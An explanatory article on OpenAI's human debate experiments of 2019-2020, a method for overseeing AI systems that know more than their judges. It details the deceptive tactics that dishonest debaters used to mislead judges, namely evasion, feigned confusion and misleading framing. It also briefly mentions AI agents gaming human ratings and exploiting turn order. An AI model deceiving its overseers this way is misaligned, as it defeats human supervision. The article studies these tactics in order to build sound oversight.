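# OpenAI's human debate experiments of 2019 and 2020

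## Why did OpenAI have people debate in place of AI systems?

In 2019 and 2020, a small team at OpenAI ran debates between people to test a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defended different answers to a question, usually a physics puzzle, and a judge who knew less physics decided which answer was better. The honest debater defended the correct answer and made only claims he or she believed. The dishonest debater defended a worse answer and was free to mislead the judge. The researchers were looking for rules under which the honest debater reliably wins. If such rules exist for people, developers might use them to train AI systems whose work no human can check directly.

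The underlying problem is one of incentives, and it arises even without AI. Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has no reason to work out a correct answer when a lazy one looks just as good. In *Writeup*, the team's first report on the debates, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used this example to explain what happens when developers reward a model according to human ratings. The ratings work while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but stop working once the model's knowledge of physics far exceeds theirs. A crude version of this failure had already occurred at OpenAI. An agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip shown to the human evaluator.

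People can show an AI system how to do some tasks, and for others they can recognise a good result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", for which people can do neither, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Developers who lack a real measure of success on such a task tend to substitute something they can measure. The paper gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which a system may learn to maximise by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

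### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to look for flaws that a human supervisor would miss. In the proposed game, two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and awards the win to the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss and the two have nothing to gain by deceiving the judge together.

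Both agents can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did at Go. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the training games. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate. If the training has worked, the model gives the answer it could have defended in one.

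"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, without either agent having gone through the beaches, fares and average temperatures. An agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because switching concedes that the original answer was not the best one.

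A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is far too large for anyone to read. The full case is an argument tree, in which smaller claims support larger ones, down to claims that a judge can check. A debate follows a single path through the tree, and the opponents choose it. If both are strong and each picks the best line available, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move in Go, but can watch two professionals play the game out and count the score.

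The debate method depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a model that lies will lose to a copy of itself with the same knowledge, and self-play will push both copies towards honesty. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, because the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings, but they also had a theoretical reason to take it seriously.

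### What a judge with little time can settle

The reason comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm H stands in for the human judge and runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as a feasible amount of work.

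Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. Now let one agent supply a piece of evidence x for H to check. The judge can then settle every question of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", where q is the question. These make up the class NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. Add an opponent, and the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that Alice has a statement x to which Bob has no successful reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" and takes the judge one level higher in what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may itself grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues stated this as a theorem: for any problem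 in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play produces the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook result already describes PSPACE problems as alternating formulas of this kind.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below a huge number x, and how many of those are below x/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives new counts, Bob again picks the false one, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. For x = 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰, a hundred halvings are enough. The judge does some addition and one primality test, and Alice's only safe strategy is to give the true total at the start.

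The debaters have a much harder job. Alice must know the exact count, and Bob must know at every stage which half contains the error. If he knows only that the total is wrong, he has to guess the half. The best method Irving and colleagues cited for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is far too many when n = 1,000. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, and it also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and asked for theoretical models that drop these assumptions.

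Nobody on the team thought real models would have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, the second report on the experiments, Barnes and Christiano said they had hoped that a trained model could represent compactly what would take a person an exponentially long argument to spell out. Debate would let the model unpack only the disputed parts, in steps a person could follow. The assumption that debaters had unlimited computing power later caused the team's most serious problem.

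### People as stand-ins for models

The theorem also leaves open whether humans can judge debates well. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate that follows only one path may rest on a premise that both agents accept and the judge does not. The experiment in the 2018 paper could not address this, since its judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When two agents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit named in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest agent did not have to commit to a particular false digit.

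The researchers wanted debates in ordinary language, which AI systems could not yet manage. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, called the language modelling of the day "insufficient for this task". In 2019 the researchers could either wait for better models or have people debate instead. Models are now capable enough that researchers use AI debaters to compare debate with rival methods, as in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025).

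*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, proposed replacing both AI debaters with people and keeping the human judge. This would make debate a social science experiment that requires no machine learning. Researchers in human-computer interaction use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine, but in the debate experiments everyone would know about the substitution. Irving and Askell thought that findings about judges would remain valuable even if debate itself went out of use, because humans would stay the same even if the algorithms changed.

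Irving and Askell were mainly unsure whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. They thought debate would amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. It would improve the verdicts of a judge who can follow an argument he or she could not have invented, and who gives up a bias once someone points it out. But if a judge welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice, the debaters will learn to supply it, and the verdicts will be worse than without debate. There may be a threshold of ability above which debate helps, and Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above it. They hoped that selecting and training judges might help, as selection and training had in forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

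Experiments of this kind have to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest, for a given judge and kind of question. If the experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because nobody has practised lying. The experimenters must choose questions whose right answer they know but the judge doesn't. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the full proof of the right one has to be too long to fit in the debate. The judge needs some facts to check, because no one can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The liar also shouldn't be detectable by hesitation or tone of voice.

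Informal trials at OpenAI had shown how much such details matter. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But the judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because inventing details quickly is hard for a human liar and might be easy for a machine. Other trials used experts in theoretical computer science and lay judges. In one, on whether two complexity classes are probably equal, the lay judge sided with the liar because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. For the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. That judge and the several people who later read the transcript all identified the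 honest debater. Irving and Askell published the transcript as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as data.

Irving and Askell also conceded that people are imperfect stand-ins for AI systems. Experts have practice explaining the truth but little practice constructing a consistent falsehood, so an honest debater may win only because the opponent lies badly, and a better liar might have deceived the judge. If a person can deceive the judge under some set of rules, however, a more capable model probably can too. They therefore expected a negative result to be easier to believe than a positive one.

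### Amplification, the team and the timeline

Irving came up with debate while trying to understand another proposal, iterated amplification. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into sub-questions, passes them to copies of an AI model and combines the replies. The model learns to imitate the combined answers, the person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Amplification and debate both break a large question into parts small enough for a person, but in amplification an independent copy of the model answers each sub-question, while in debate the answer comes from an agent with a position to defend. Elizabeth Barnes,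 who ran many of the human debates, said on Daniel Filan's podcast in 2021 that she and, she thought, Christiano mostly did not expect anyone to train AI systems with debate. They studied it because it was easier to think about than amplification and had basically the same limitations. It was also easier to stage, because an amplification tree with thirty nodes needs thirty people, each ignorant of the rest, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. She thought Irving took debate more seriously as a training method.

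When Irving and Askell's paper came out in February 2019, OpenAI published a post about it, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which described the research as just starting and advertised full-time jobs for social scientists. The experiments began in earnest in the second half of that year, under a team called "Reflection-Humans" whose main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. The team published its first report in early 2020. In August 2020 Barnes appealed for outsiders who were good at physics and had a talent for "argumentation and deception" to argue dishonestly against trained honest debaters. Barnes and Christiano published the second report in December 2020. By then William Saunders had built the web interface for the debates, and Joe Collman had helped develop the rules. The report described a series of fixes to those rules and one kind of dishonest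 argument that the researchers had no fix for.

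## How were the debates run, and what counted as success?

In each debate, the judge had to work out which of two debaters was defending the correct answer. The work was fairly informal, and Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for it. The debaters played to win, and the researchers changed the rules when the game rewarded dishonesty. Between mid-2019 and the end of 2020, they also changed the questions, the judges and the definition of success.

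### From reading questions to physics puzzles

In one early task, the debaters could read a whole text, while the judge saw only limited quotes from it. A reading task like this is easy to set up, because hiding the text is enough to create the gap in knowledge. But the judge lacks only the text and could probably answer the question after reading it. Barnes and colleagues preferred physics puzzles, partly because these require concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, a difficulty they thought debate would eventually have to handle.

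According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), early debate experiments by other researchers focused on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set, and let the judge see only short, verified quotes from the text. A judge can rely on those quotes, but a physics debate has no hidden passage that contains the answer. Success on reading questions is therefore weak evidence that a judge could follow an argument built on unfamiliar concepts.

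The puzzles came from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*. They are short but tricky, range from mechanics to relativity, and require careful understanding more than calculation. By August 2020 the team mostly used a few of the harder questions from the book's first sections, plus some puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics.

Barnes and colleagues wanted six properties in a question:

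1. Smart, attentive judges often choose the wrong answer, but debaters reliably choose the right one.
2. The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
3. No simple, knock-down argument settles it.
4. It needs little formal mathematics.
5. The debaters can answer because they understand the problem, not just because they have observed what happens.
6. To anyone who understands the problem, one answer is clearly right.

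Some requirements for a good debate question conflict. A question that is too hard for smart judges may also be too hard for the experimenters, who need to know which claims in a debate are true and how the claims support one another. The experimenters had an advantage because they could read the answer, discuss it and study the physics behind it. They avoided questions that depend on a single insight because they wanted debates that combine several lines of reasoning. They also avoided formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to investigate fuzzier reasoning.

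A question about slinkies, the toy springs, failed because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of the answer. Videos show beyond doubt what a slinky does in the situation described, but an honest debater could only have reported that it happens. The team neither expected nor required debate to work in such a case. Leaving these questions out was reasonable for a first test, but it limited what a success could prove. A trained model may know many things only because a pattern held in its data, and Barnes told Filan that debate is a poor way to extract that kind of knowledge.

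When someone tried to construct the dishonest argument for several other promising questions, they found that the question was underspecified and that a reasonable person could defend a different answer. The team hoped that changing the question's details would often fix this.

The researchers said they were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". If the honest debater loses on a question that everyone running the debate understands, the cause is easier to isolate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had also called for enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, but the list of six requirements leaves this out. A handful of well-understood questions is enough to find weaknesses in the rules, but too small to estimate how often the honest debater wins in general.

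### The ice-cube puzzle

One of the team's example questions is about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it, floating in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

Suppose the ice and its trapped air together weigh 90 g. By Archimedes' principle, a floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the cube displaces 90 g, or 90 ml, of water. Almost all of the 90 g is ice, which melts into about 90 ml of water, so the level stays the same. Walorski, in *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, suggests picturing the hole the floating ice would leave if someone removed it without disturbing the water. The meltwater exactly fills that hole.

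The bubble is a distraction because it makes the cube float higher without changing how much water it displaces. *Ice Cube Melting in Water* (Blinder, 2013) gives the density of ice as 0.917 times that of water, so a solid 90 g cube takes up about 98 ml, with 90 ml below the surface and 8 ml above. Adding a 20 ml bubble increases the volume to 118 ml but hardly changes the weight, so 90 ml is still below the surface and 28 ml is above.

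People find even the version without a bubble hard. In a University of Illinois *Physics 101* quiz on a plain ice cube in a full glass, students split 55%, 17% and 29% among the three options, so at most 55% were right.

Epstein's original puzzle has three baths, each full to the brim with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains air, another unfrozen water and the last a railway spike. When the ice melts, the level stays the same in the first two baths and falls in the third. The same fall happens if a 7.8 g iron nail replaces the bubble in the 90 g cube. The cube and nail together weigh 97.8 g, so they displace 97.8 ml of water while they float. After the ice melts, the nail lies on the bottom and displaces only its own volume, about 1 ml. Adding the 90 ml of meltwater makes 91 ml, so the level falls.

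A Physics Forums user called neorich had read the book's explanation and still thought that the level should fall in the bath with the air bubble. Neorich argued that the iceberg displaces slightly more water than the ice alone would, because air has weight, and that the meltwater cannot make up the difference once the air escapes. The premise is true, and someone who has never studied buoyancy would struggle to say what is wrong with the conclusion.

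In the 90 g cube, 20 ml of air at ordinary pressure weighs about 0.02 g, so the argument implies a fall of 0.02 ml, which nobody would notice. A more careful calculation removes even this effect, because the bubble adds 20 ml to the part of the cube above the surface, and the buoyancy from the extra air displaced there cancels the weight of the air inside. An honest debater would need to know all this and explain it to someone who might not have heard of Archimedes' principle.

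### From crowd workers to a 90% target

In the third quarter of 2019 the team planned a fairly conventional study. Two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers would then show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines.

The easier baseline was how often judges chose the right answer before they saw any information. If judges did no better than this after a debate, they had learned nothing from it. For the harder baseline, the judge read one explanation, which argued for either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Comparing debates with this baseline tests whether having an opponent helps. A judge who believes every explanation will be right only as often as the explanations are, but judges should do better in a debate because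 an opponent can object.

Researchers still use similar comparisons. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had lay judges choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three short turns. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it. Accuracy in that condition barely changed, going from about 51% to 49%.

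That result is a success by the standards of the original plan, because debate helped the judges and a single adviser did not. But debate was still far from reliable, since the debater with the false statement won 42% of the time. Both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, as in the format OpenAI's team later devised, but no rule narrowed the dispute to a single claim. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's full set of rules would work.

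OpenAI's researchers initially dropped the statistical plan for practical reasons. Mechanical Turk workers tend to finish tasks as quickly as they can, and the team doubted it could get good data from them even after screening for ability. The researchers also suspected that judges and debaters needed to interact more, so they switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. Even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, the debates did not work reliably, because dishonest debaters could often steer attention away from the flaws in their arguments.

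This made careless judging a less likely explanation, and it changed what the team wanted to measure. In theory, the honest debater has a systematic advantage because they can direct the judge to the exact place where the opponent's argument fails. Barnes and colleagues wanted to see that advantage in practice before they trusted the method. Their target was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Success also required the experimenters and participants to come away feeling that dishonest answers are at a fundamental disadvantage.

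A high target makes sense for a method of training AI systems because training reinforces whatever wins. If some dishonest strategy wins regularly, a model can learn it even if honesty has a small advantage on average. The time limit matters too, because a method that needs an hour of a careful person's time per verdict would be expensive to use on a large scale.

The target was also much quicker to test. An experimenter needs roughly 200 verdicts to distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the honest debater wins nine debates in ten, the chance of losing three or more out of five is below 1%, so three losses in five debates are enough to conclude that the rules have missed the target. The team could change a rule, run a few debates and learn something within days.

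A later paper, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also criticises comparisons with a baseline, but for a different reason. It argues that improvement in judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a method meant to align AI systems, and proposes measuring how much better an agent scores by telling the truth than by deceiving. The two measures are nearly the same in OpenAI's debates, because one debater always defended the correct answer and the judge's accuracy was also the honest debater's win rate.

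### Run, break, diagnose, redesign

By the last quarter of 2019 the researchers were testing new rules mostly among themselves, because they saw no point in recruiting many outside judges and debaters while the rules still had failures that were easy to find. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides.

The team worked in cycles, each starting with some debates under the current rules. If the honest side won reliably, the next step was to try harder to break the rules, with more debates, harder questions, hostile testers from inside and outside OpenAI, or a bounty. If the honest side lost, the researchers tried to state the problem precisely, with a practical example or a theoretical description. They then designed a rule to fix it without creating another problem, fitted the rule into the existing format, and made sure people could debate that way.

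Barnes and colleagues expected the loop to end in one of two ways. They might find a format in which the honest debater wins on the hardest questions against the most devious opponents they could find. Or they might find a clear reason why debate cannot work for some class of questions, or at least one question on which a dishonest strategy reliably wins. They considered either result useful, but conceded that success with human debaters might not carry over to debaters with superhuman skill.

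This way of working is good at finding failures but less good at establishing success, because people who write the rules, play the debates and diagnose the losses may all miss the same trick. So the team needed judges who did not know the physics and dishonest debaters who had no stake in whether the rules worked.

### Judges and liars from outside

In 2020 the team returned to online workers as judges. Barnes and Christiano wrote that workers from Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies, gave low-quality judgements, at least partly because of inattention or weak critical reasoning. But Barnes said in her public appeal of August 2020 and in the interview with Filan that the judges came from Mechanical Turk. Neither she nor Christiano explained why these accounts name different services.

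To select better judges, the team wrote a short test of attentiveness and critical reasoning and paired it with a physics quiz, whose problems were much easier than the ones in the debates. A candidate had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one of the easy physics problems *wrong*. The second condition was meant to exclude people who might solve the debate question by themselves, since their correct verdicts wouldn't show that the debate had helped. It was a loose filter, because someone who knew a fair amount of physics could still miss one problem and qualify. The reasoning test was much stricter, so any success with these judges would apply to people selected for careful reasoning, not to the public. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had suggested that such selection might be necessary.

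The rules narrowed each debate, round by round, to a single disputed point, so the judge could mostly ignore the earlier rounds when deciding the final one. Judges had five minutes to make that decision.

Another problem was that the puzzles did not always state their assumptions. In the ice-cube puzzle, for example, a debater might ask whether "stay the same" allows for changes too small to see. Arguing over such details would have tested the book's wording rather than the debate method, and even a long explanation of the question would have left some ambiguity. The team therefore added a "question-definer", a person the debaters could ask what the original question meant and whose answer counted as the truth.

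The question-definer saw only the debaters' queries about wording, not the debate itself. The definer could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications the book usually makes, but could not see the answer to the problem under debate. The definer was also supposed to know no more physics than a judge, which presumably reduced the risk of a clarification revealing expert knowledge of the answer.

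In her August appeal, Barnes stated the prediction the team wanted to test. The debater with the better answer should win, provided they understand why the answer is good and have practised the honest strategy a little. These conditions are fair, because a model trained by debate would have practised a great deal. But they make the prediction harder to refute, since after a loss the researchers could blame the rules or conclude that the honest debater had not understood the physics well enough.

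Training the honest players was one way to reduce this uncertainty. OpenAI offered $30 an hour to people who would learn the role, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months, which comes to at least 40 hours and $1,200 per person.

For the other side, Barnes looked for people who believed a winning dishonest strategy existed and wanted to prove it. They had to be free during the day, California time. She asked them to fight hard in the debates but to cooperate in working out fair rules for the test. She offered no payment at first, but invited people who would take part only for pay or prizes to get in touch.

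The team planned to start with a few of these opponents. Barnes expected them to find flaws in the experiment's rules before any in the debate method, and the team would fix the rules first. If honest debaters still won, OpenAI would probably make the test harder by recruiting more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins.

In their December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano mention no prizes and give no win rates. They thank Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez, who took part in many of the debates and also helped the researchers think through why the debates failed. They also name four contractors who participated.

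## How did dishonest debaters win when debate was free-form?

In the team's first format, debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters (about sixty words). There were almost no other rules, and debaters did not have to include anything in particular or answer the previous statement. The debates stayed unreliable even when able judges spent an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues did not report how often the honest debater lost, but they described how it happened.

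In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often keep the discussion from settling on any one claim. That helped because if the honest debater can keep the discussion on a flaw, the opponent can only use claims that still look true under close inspection, and a wrong answer is hard to defend with those.

The informal game with a photograph of a cat or a dog had a safeguard against avoiding claims, because each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right, as Irving and colleagues pointed out. A physics debate has no pixel to reveal, so a debater who avoids a claim does not visibly concede anything.

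### Ways to avoid an answer

The simplest tactic was to ignore a question and write about something else. After a few turns both sides had unanswered questions, and judges found it hard to keep track of them. Judges also couldn't infer much from an unanswered question, since an honest debater with 350 characters has to leave some points unanswered too. In competitive debating, speakers lose credit for arguments they fail to answer. Irving and colleagues had dropped this convention so that a debater could win by exposing a single flaw, however many other arguments the opponent had made. That keeps debates short, but it also gives an evasive debater an excuse for not answering.

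A debater could also pretend not to understand. Asking what the opponent means uses up a turn and looks cooperative. A judge who didn't understand the question either will think the request is reasonable. In a variant Barnes described to Filan, the debater replies as if the criticism had been about something else. To notice this, a judge needs to know enough physics to understand the original criticism.

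A complaint that the question is badly specified is harder to dismiss because it is often true, as the researchers had found with their own puzzles. Any short question about floating ice leaves something out, and a person must understand buoyancy to know which omissions could change the answer. A judge who penalised all such complaints would also penalise honest debaters who needed a clarification.

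A dishonest debater could also answer a question with a new one. The honest debater then had to use part of the next statement to reply, or else look evasive too. Either way, the judge now had two open questions and no obvious reason to consider the original more important.

In many debates, both debaters kept rewording their most compelling points. The judge then had to decide which case sounded better overall, the kind of judgement debate was supposed to make unnecessary. This favoured the dishonest debater, because the team had chosen questions that smart, attentive people often get wrong.

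Repetition was also a problem in pilot debates at New York University in which the judge could not take part. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports that the debaters could be baited into arguing the same points repeatedly, and were not always sure whether they had already refuted them.

Under the 2018 rule, a debater who switched arguments lost. This did not prevent these tactics, because a debater who asks for a clarification or raises their own question has not withdrawn an argument.

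### An exchange about icebergs

Barnes and colleagues published one short exchange from a debate about Epstein's icebergs, in which debater A is honest and debater B is dishonest. A first notes that the two agree on something, presumably that the water level stays the same when an ordinary iceberg melts. A then asks B whether the level would still stay the same, "regardless of the variation", if the ice had frozen unevenly and some parts were denser than others.

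This is a good question because either answer hurts B. A floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, however that weight is distributed inside it. An air bubble is just an extreme case of uneven density, since it weighs almost nothing. If B says yes, B has nearly conceded the case of the bath with the air bubble, and can only argue that air differs from very light ice in a relevant way. If B says no, B has to explain why the distribution of weight matters, and A can attack that explanation.

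B instead asks what A means by the density varying, and then whether A has in mind a case where the overall density stays constant. The answers make no difference here. As long as the iceberg floats, the water level stays the same whether or not the average density changes, and A had already said that the variation could be of any kind. But the questions sound careful, because an object's average density is different from the density of its parts. A judge would have to understand the physics to see that B did not need the clarification.

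B then adds "Also, Q for you" and asks why A gives the same answer for two of the icebergs, apparently the ones containing air and unfrozen water, when their densities differ. A had asked B to say whether density matters. B instead makes A explain why it doesn't, and hints that different densities should produce different results. B's whole statement is three questions and takes no position that A could refute. According to Barnes and colleagues, B was stalling and trying to control the debate's direction.

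An outsider would think both debaters are asking sensible questions about density. A now has 350 characters to clarify the original question, answer B's question and press for a reply.

### Control of the framework

Some dishonest debaters won by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, without dodging anything. Their claims within that breakdown were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

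A debater making this kind of argument about the ice cube might say that a bubble below the waterline lifts more of the ice above the surface, and that this ice adds water to the glass when it melts, so the level should rise.

Both premises are true. If the 90 g cube described earlier has a 20 ml bubble below the waterline, the ice above the surface increases from 8 ml to 28 ml, which melts into about 26 ml of water. But the argument leaves out what happens below the surface. The submerged part takes up 90 ml, including the bubble, and melts into only about 64 ml of water. This loss of about 26 ml offsets the water added from above, so the water level doesn't change.

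The honest debater cannot call either premise false. They have to explain what is missing and do the calculation for the submerged part, or persuade the judge that dividing the cube at the waterline is a bad approach. Either way, the debate is now about the opponent's breakdown of the problem, and the judge may never properly consider the honest debater's much shorter argument from Archimedes' principle.

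Barnes and colleagues thought that debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when the honest debater built the case and the opponent attacked it. This was their impression from their own debates, and they did not measure the difference. The problem continued after debates stopped being free-form. In their December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano listed "misleading implications" separately from evasiveness, with a separate rule to address them.

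### Three kinds of symmetry

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a related concern. In policy debate, a competitive format used in American schools and universities, attacking an argument and defending one are known to differ in difficulty. If attacking is easier, a dishonest debater could just criticise, and would never have to make a claim that might turn out to be false.

The team also worried about the order of turns. The debater who goes first can choose the framework, and the one who goes last can make a claim that nobody has a chance to answer. AI critics trained in 2026 did learn to exploit going last. Irving and colleagues had already seen an effect of order in their experiment with handwritten digits, where the player who moves second can respond to what the first has revealed. In the six-pixel game, when the dishonest agent could adapt its false digit as it went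 along, the honest agent won 81.5% of the time when it moved second but only 67.4% when it moved first. When the dishonest agent had to name its digit in advance, the honest agent won 90.4% and 87.4% of the time, so the effect of order fell from about 14 percentage points to 3.

The 2018 paper suggested several remedies. The judge could compare two debates with the order reversed, but would then have twice as much to read. The second player could receive a few points of compensation, as in Go, if judges could give scores instead of just naming a winner. Or the debaters could move simultaneously, which would make the game symmetrical but might make it noisier or harder for a model to learn.

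OpenAI's team chose simultaneous moves. They also required each debater to make a constructive argument for their own answer and gave each a chance to attack the other's. An honest debater would then always be able to present their own framework to the judge, and a dishonest one could not win by criticism alone.

Later researchers adopted some of this. Michael and colleagues had debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, so that neither could frame the question by speaking first and a dishonest debater could not build a story around the honest one's argument. After the opening, the debaters took turns so that the judge could follow the thread more easily. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used two simultaneous turns for its AI debaters.

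Debaters who write at the same time can still ignore each other's questions, so the team also needed rules that narrowed the dispute to one claim.

### Would a better judge have solved the problem?

Filan asked Barnes whether the failure was one of human comprehension, and whether a clever enough reader would notice that one debater had pointed out a real flaw and the other had dodged it. Barnes thought the problem was "a bit more fundamental than that". If two physicists discuss a problem that a layperson does not understand, and each says there is a flaw in the other's argument, the layperson may follow every sentence and still not know which alleged flaw to pursue.

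The debaters know where the flaw in an argument is, but if the judge chose where to look, Barnes said, the judge would be guessing every time. Suppose a long argument contains a single flaw, and someone must choose five times which half of the remaining argument to examine. A person who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the flaw, while an honest debater who knows where it is will reach it every time.

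Barnes concluded that the rules should let debaters choose what to examine, so that the debate would use their knowledge. But a dishonest debater could then steer the debate to a pointless question and force a draw. Barnes considered this as worrying as a dishonest win, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless. The later rules therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for making the choice.

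OpenAI's hour-long debates are consistent with Barnes's argument but do not prove it. The judges may have failed because they could not tell which flaw was real or because the honest debaters argued badly, but the team published no breakdown of the losses.

Michael and colleagues published results from debates that were also in free text, with up to 750 characters per turn. The debates concerned science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Up to 250 characters per turn could be verbatim quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Over 154 debates, judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time. The researchers assigned one or more causes to each wrong verdict. In 38% of these cases the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.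 In only 4% would even an attentive judge have found the debate difficult to follow.

These figures suggest that closer reading can make a considerable difference. Each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that may be luck, because the 19 participants judged an average of only about eight of these debates each.

The quotes probably explain much of the difference from OpenAI's experience. A quote can settle a disagreement, as the revealed pixel did, and the physics debates had nothing similar. Michael and colleagues also say OpenAI's debates lacked questions from the judge, but judges in the early free-form debates could interact with the debaters, and those debates still failed.

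The gap between the two sets of results may also be smaller than it looks. An 84% rate would have missed OpenAI's 90% target, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked winning strategies or given up too easily.

Barnes's argument is therefore convincing when the judge has nothing to check, but it does not cover every tactic in the free-form debates. A judge who knows no physics can still notice that B has not answered A's question and insist on a reply. The judge does need physics to decide whether that reply is any good. The argument also assumes that the honest debater knows where the flaw is, which the team later found was not true on some questions.

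## How did later rules narrow a debate to one claim?

By the end of 2019, the team had replaced free-form debate with a series of short rounds. Each new round was about one disputed point from the previous round, and the last round decided the whole debate. A debater could no longer avoid a question by writing about something else, because the rules determined the next topic. Barnes and colleagues also considered formal styles of argument and ways of making debaters commit to their claims in advance, but they found this series of rounds most promising.

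### The rules of late 2019

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The judge has to decide whether the claim with the objection attached is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. A depth limit caps the number of rounds. A round works like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four smaller claims that support the debater's position. The position and its supporting claims together can take up at most 250 characters.
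2. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. An objection can attack a single claim or the way the claims fit together. A debater may raise any number of objections but has only 250 characters for all of them.
3. If the depth limit allows another round, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument. A debater who challenges an objection accepts that the whole debate may depend on it.
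4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. If nobody has challenged an objection, or the depth limit has reached zero, the debate ends. The judge receives the text of every round, but uses the earlier ones only for context. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

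A debater can write about forty words in 250 characters. To save space, debaters could assign a number to a phrase and then use the number in its place.

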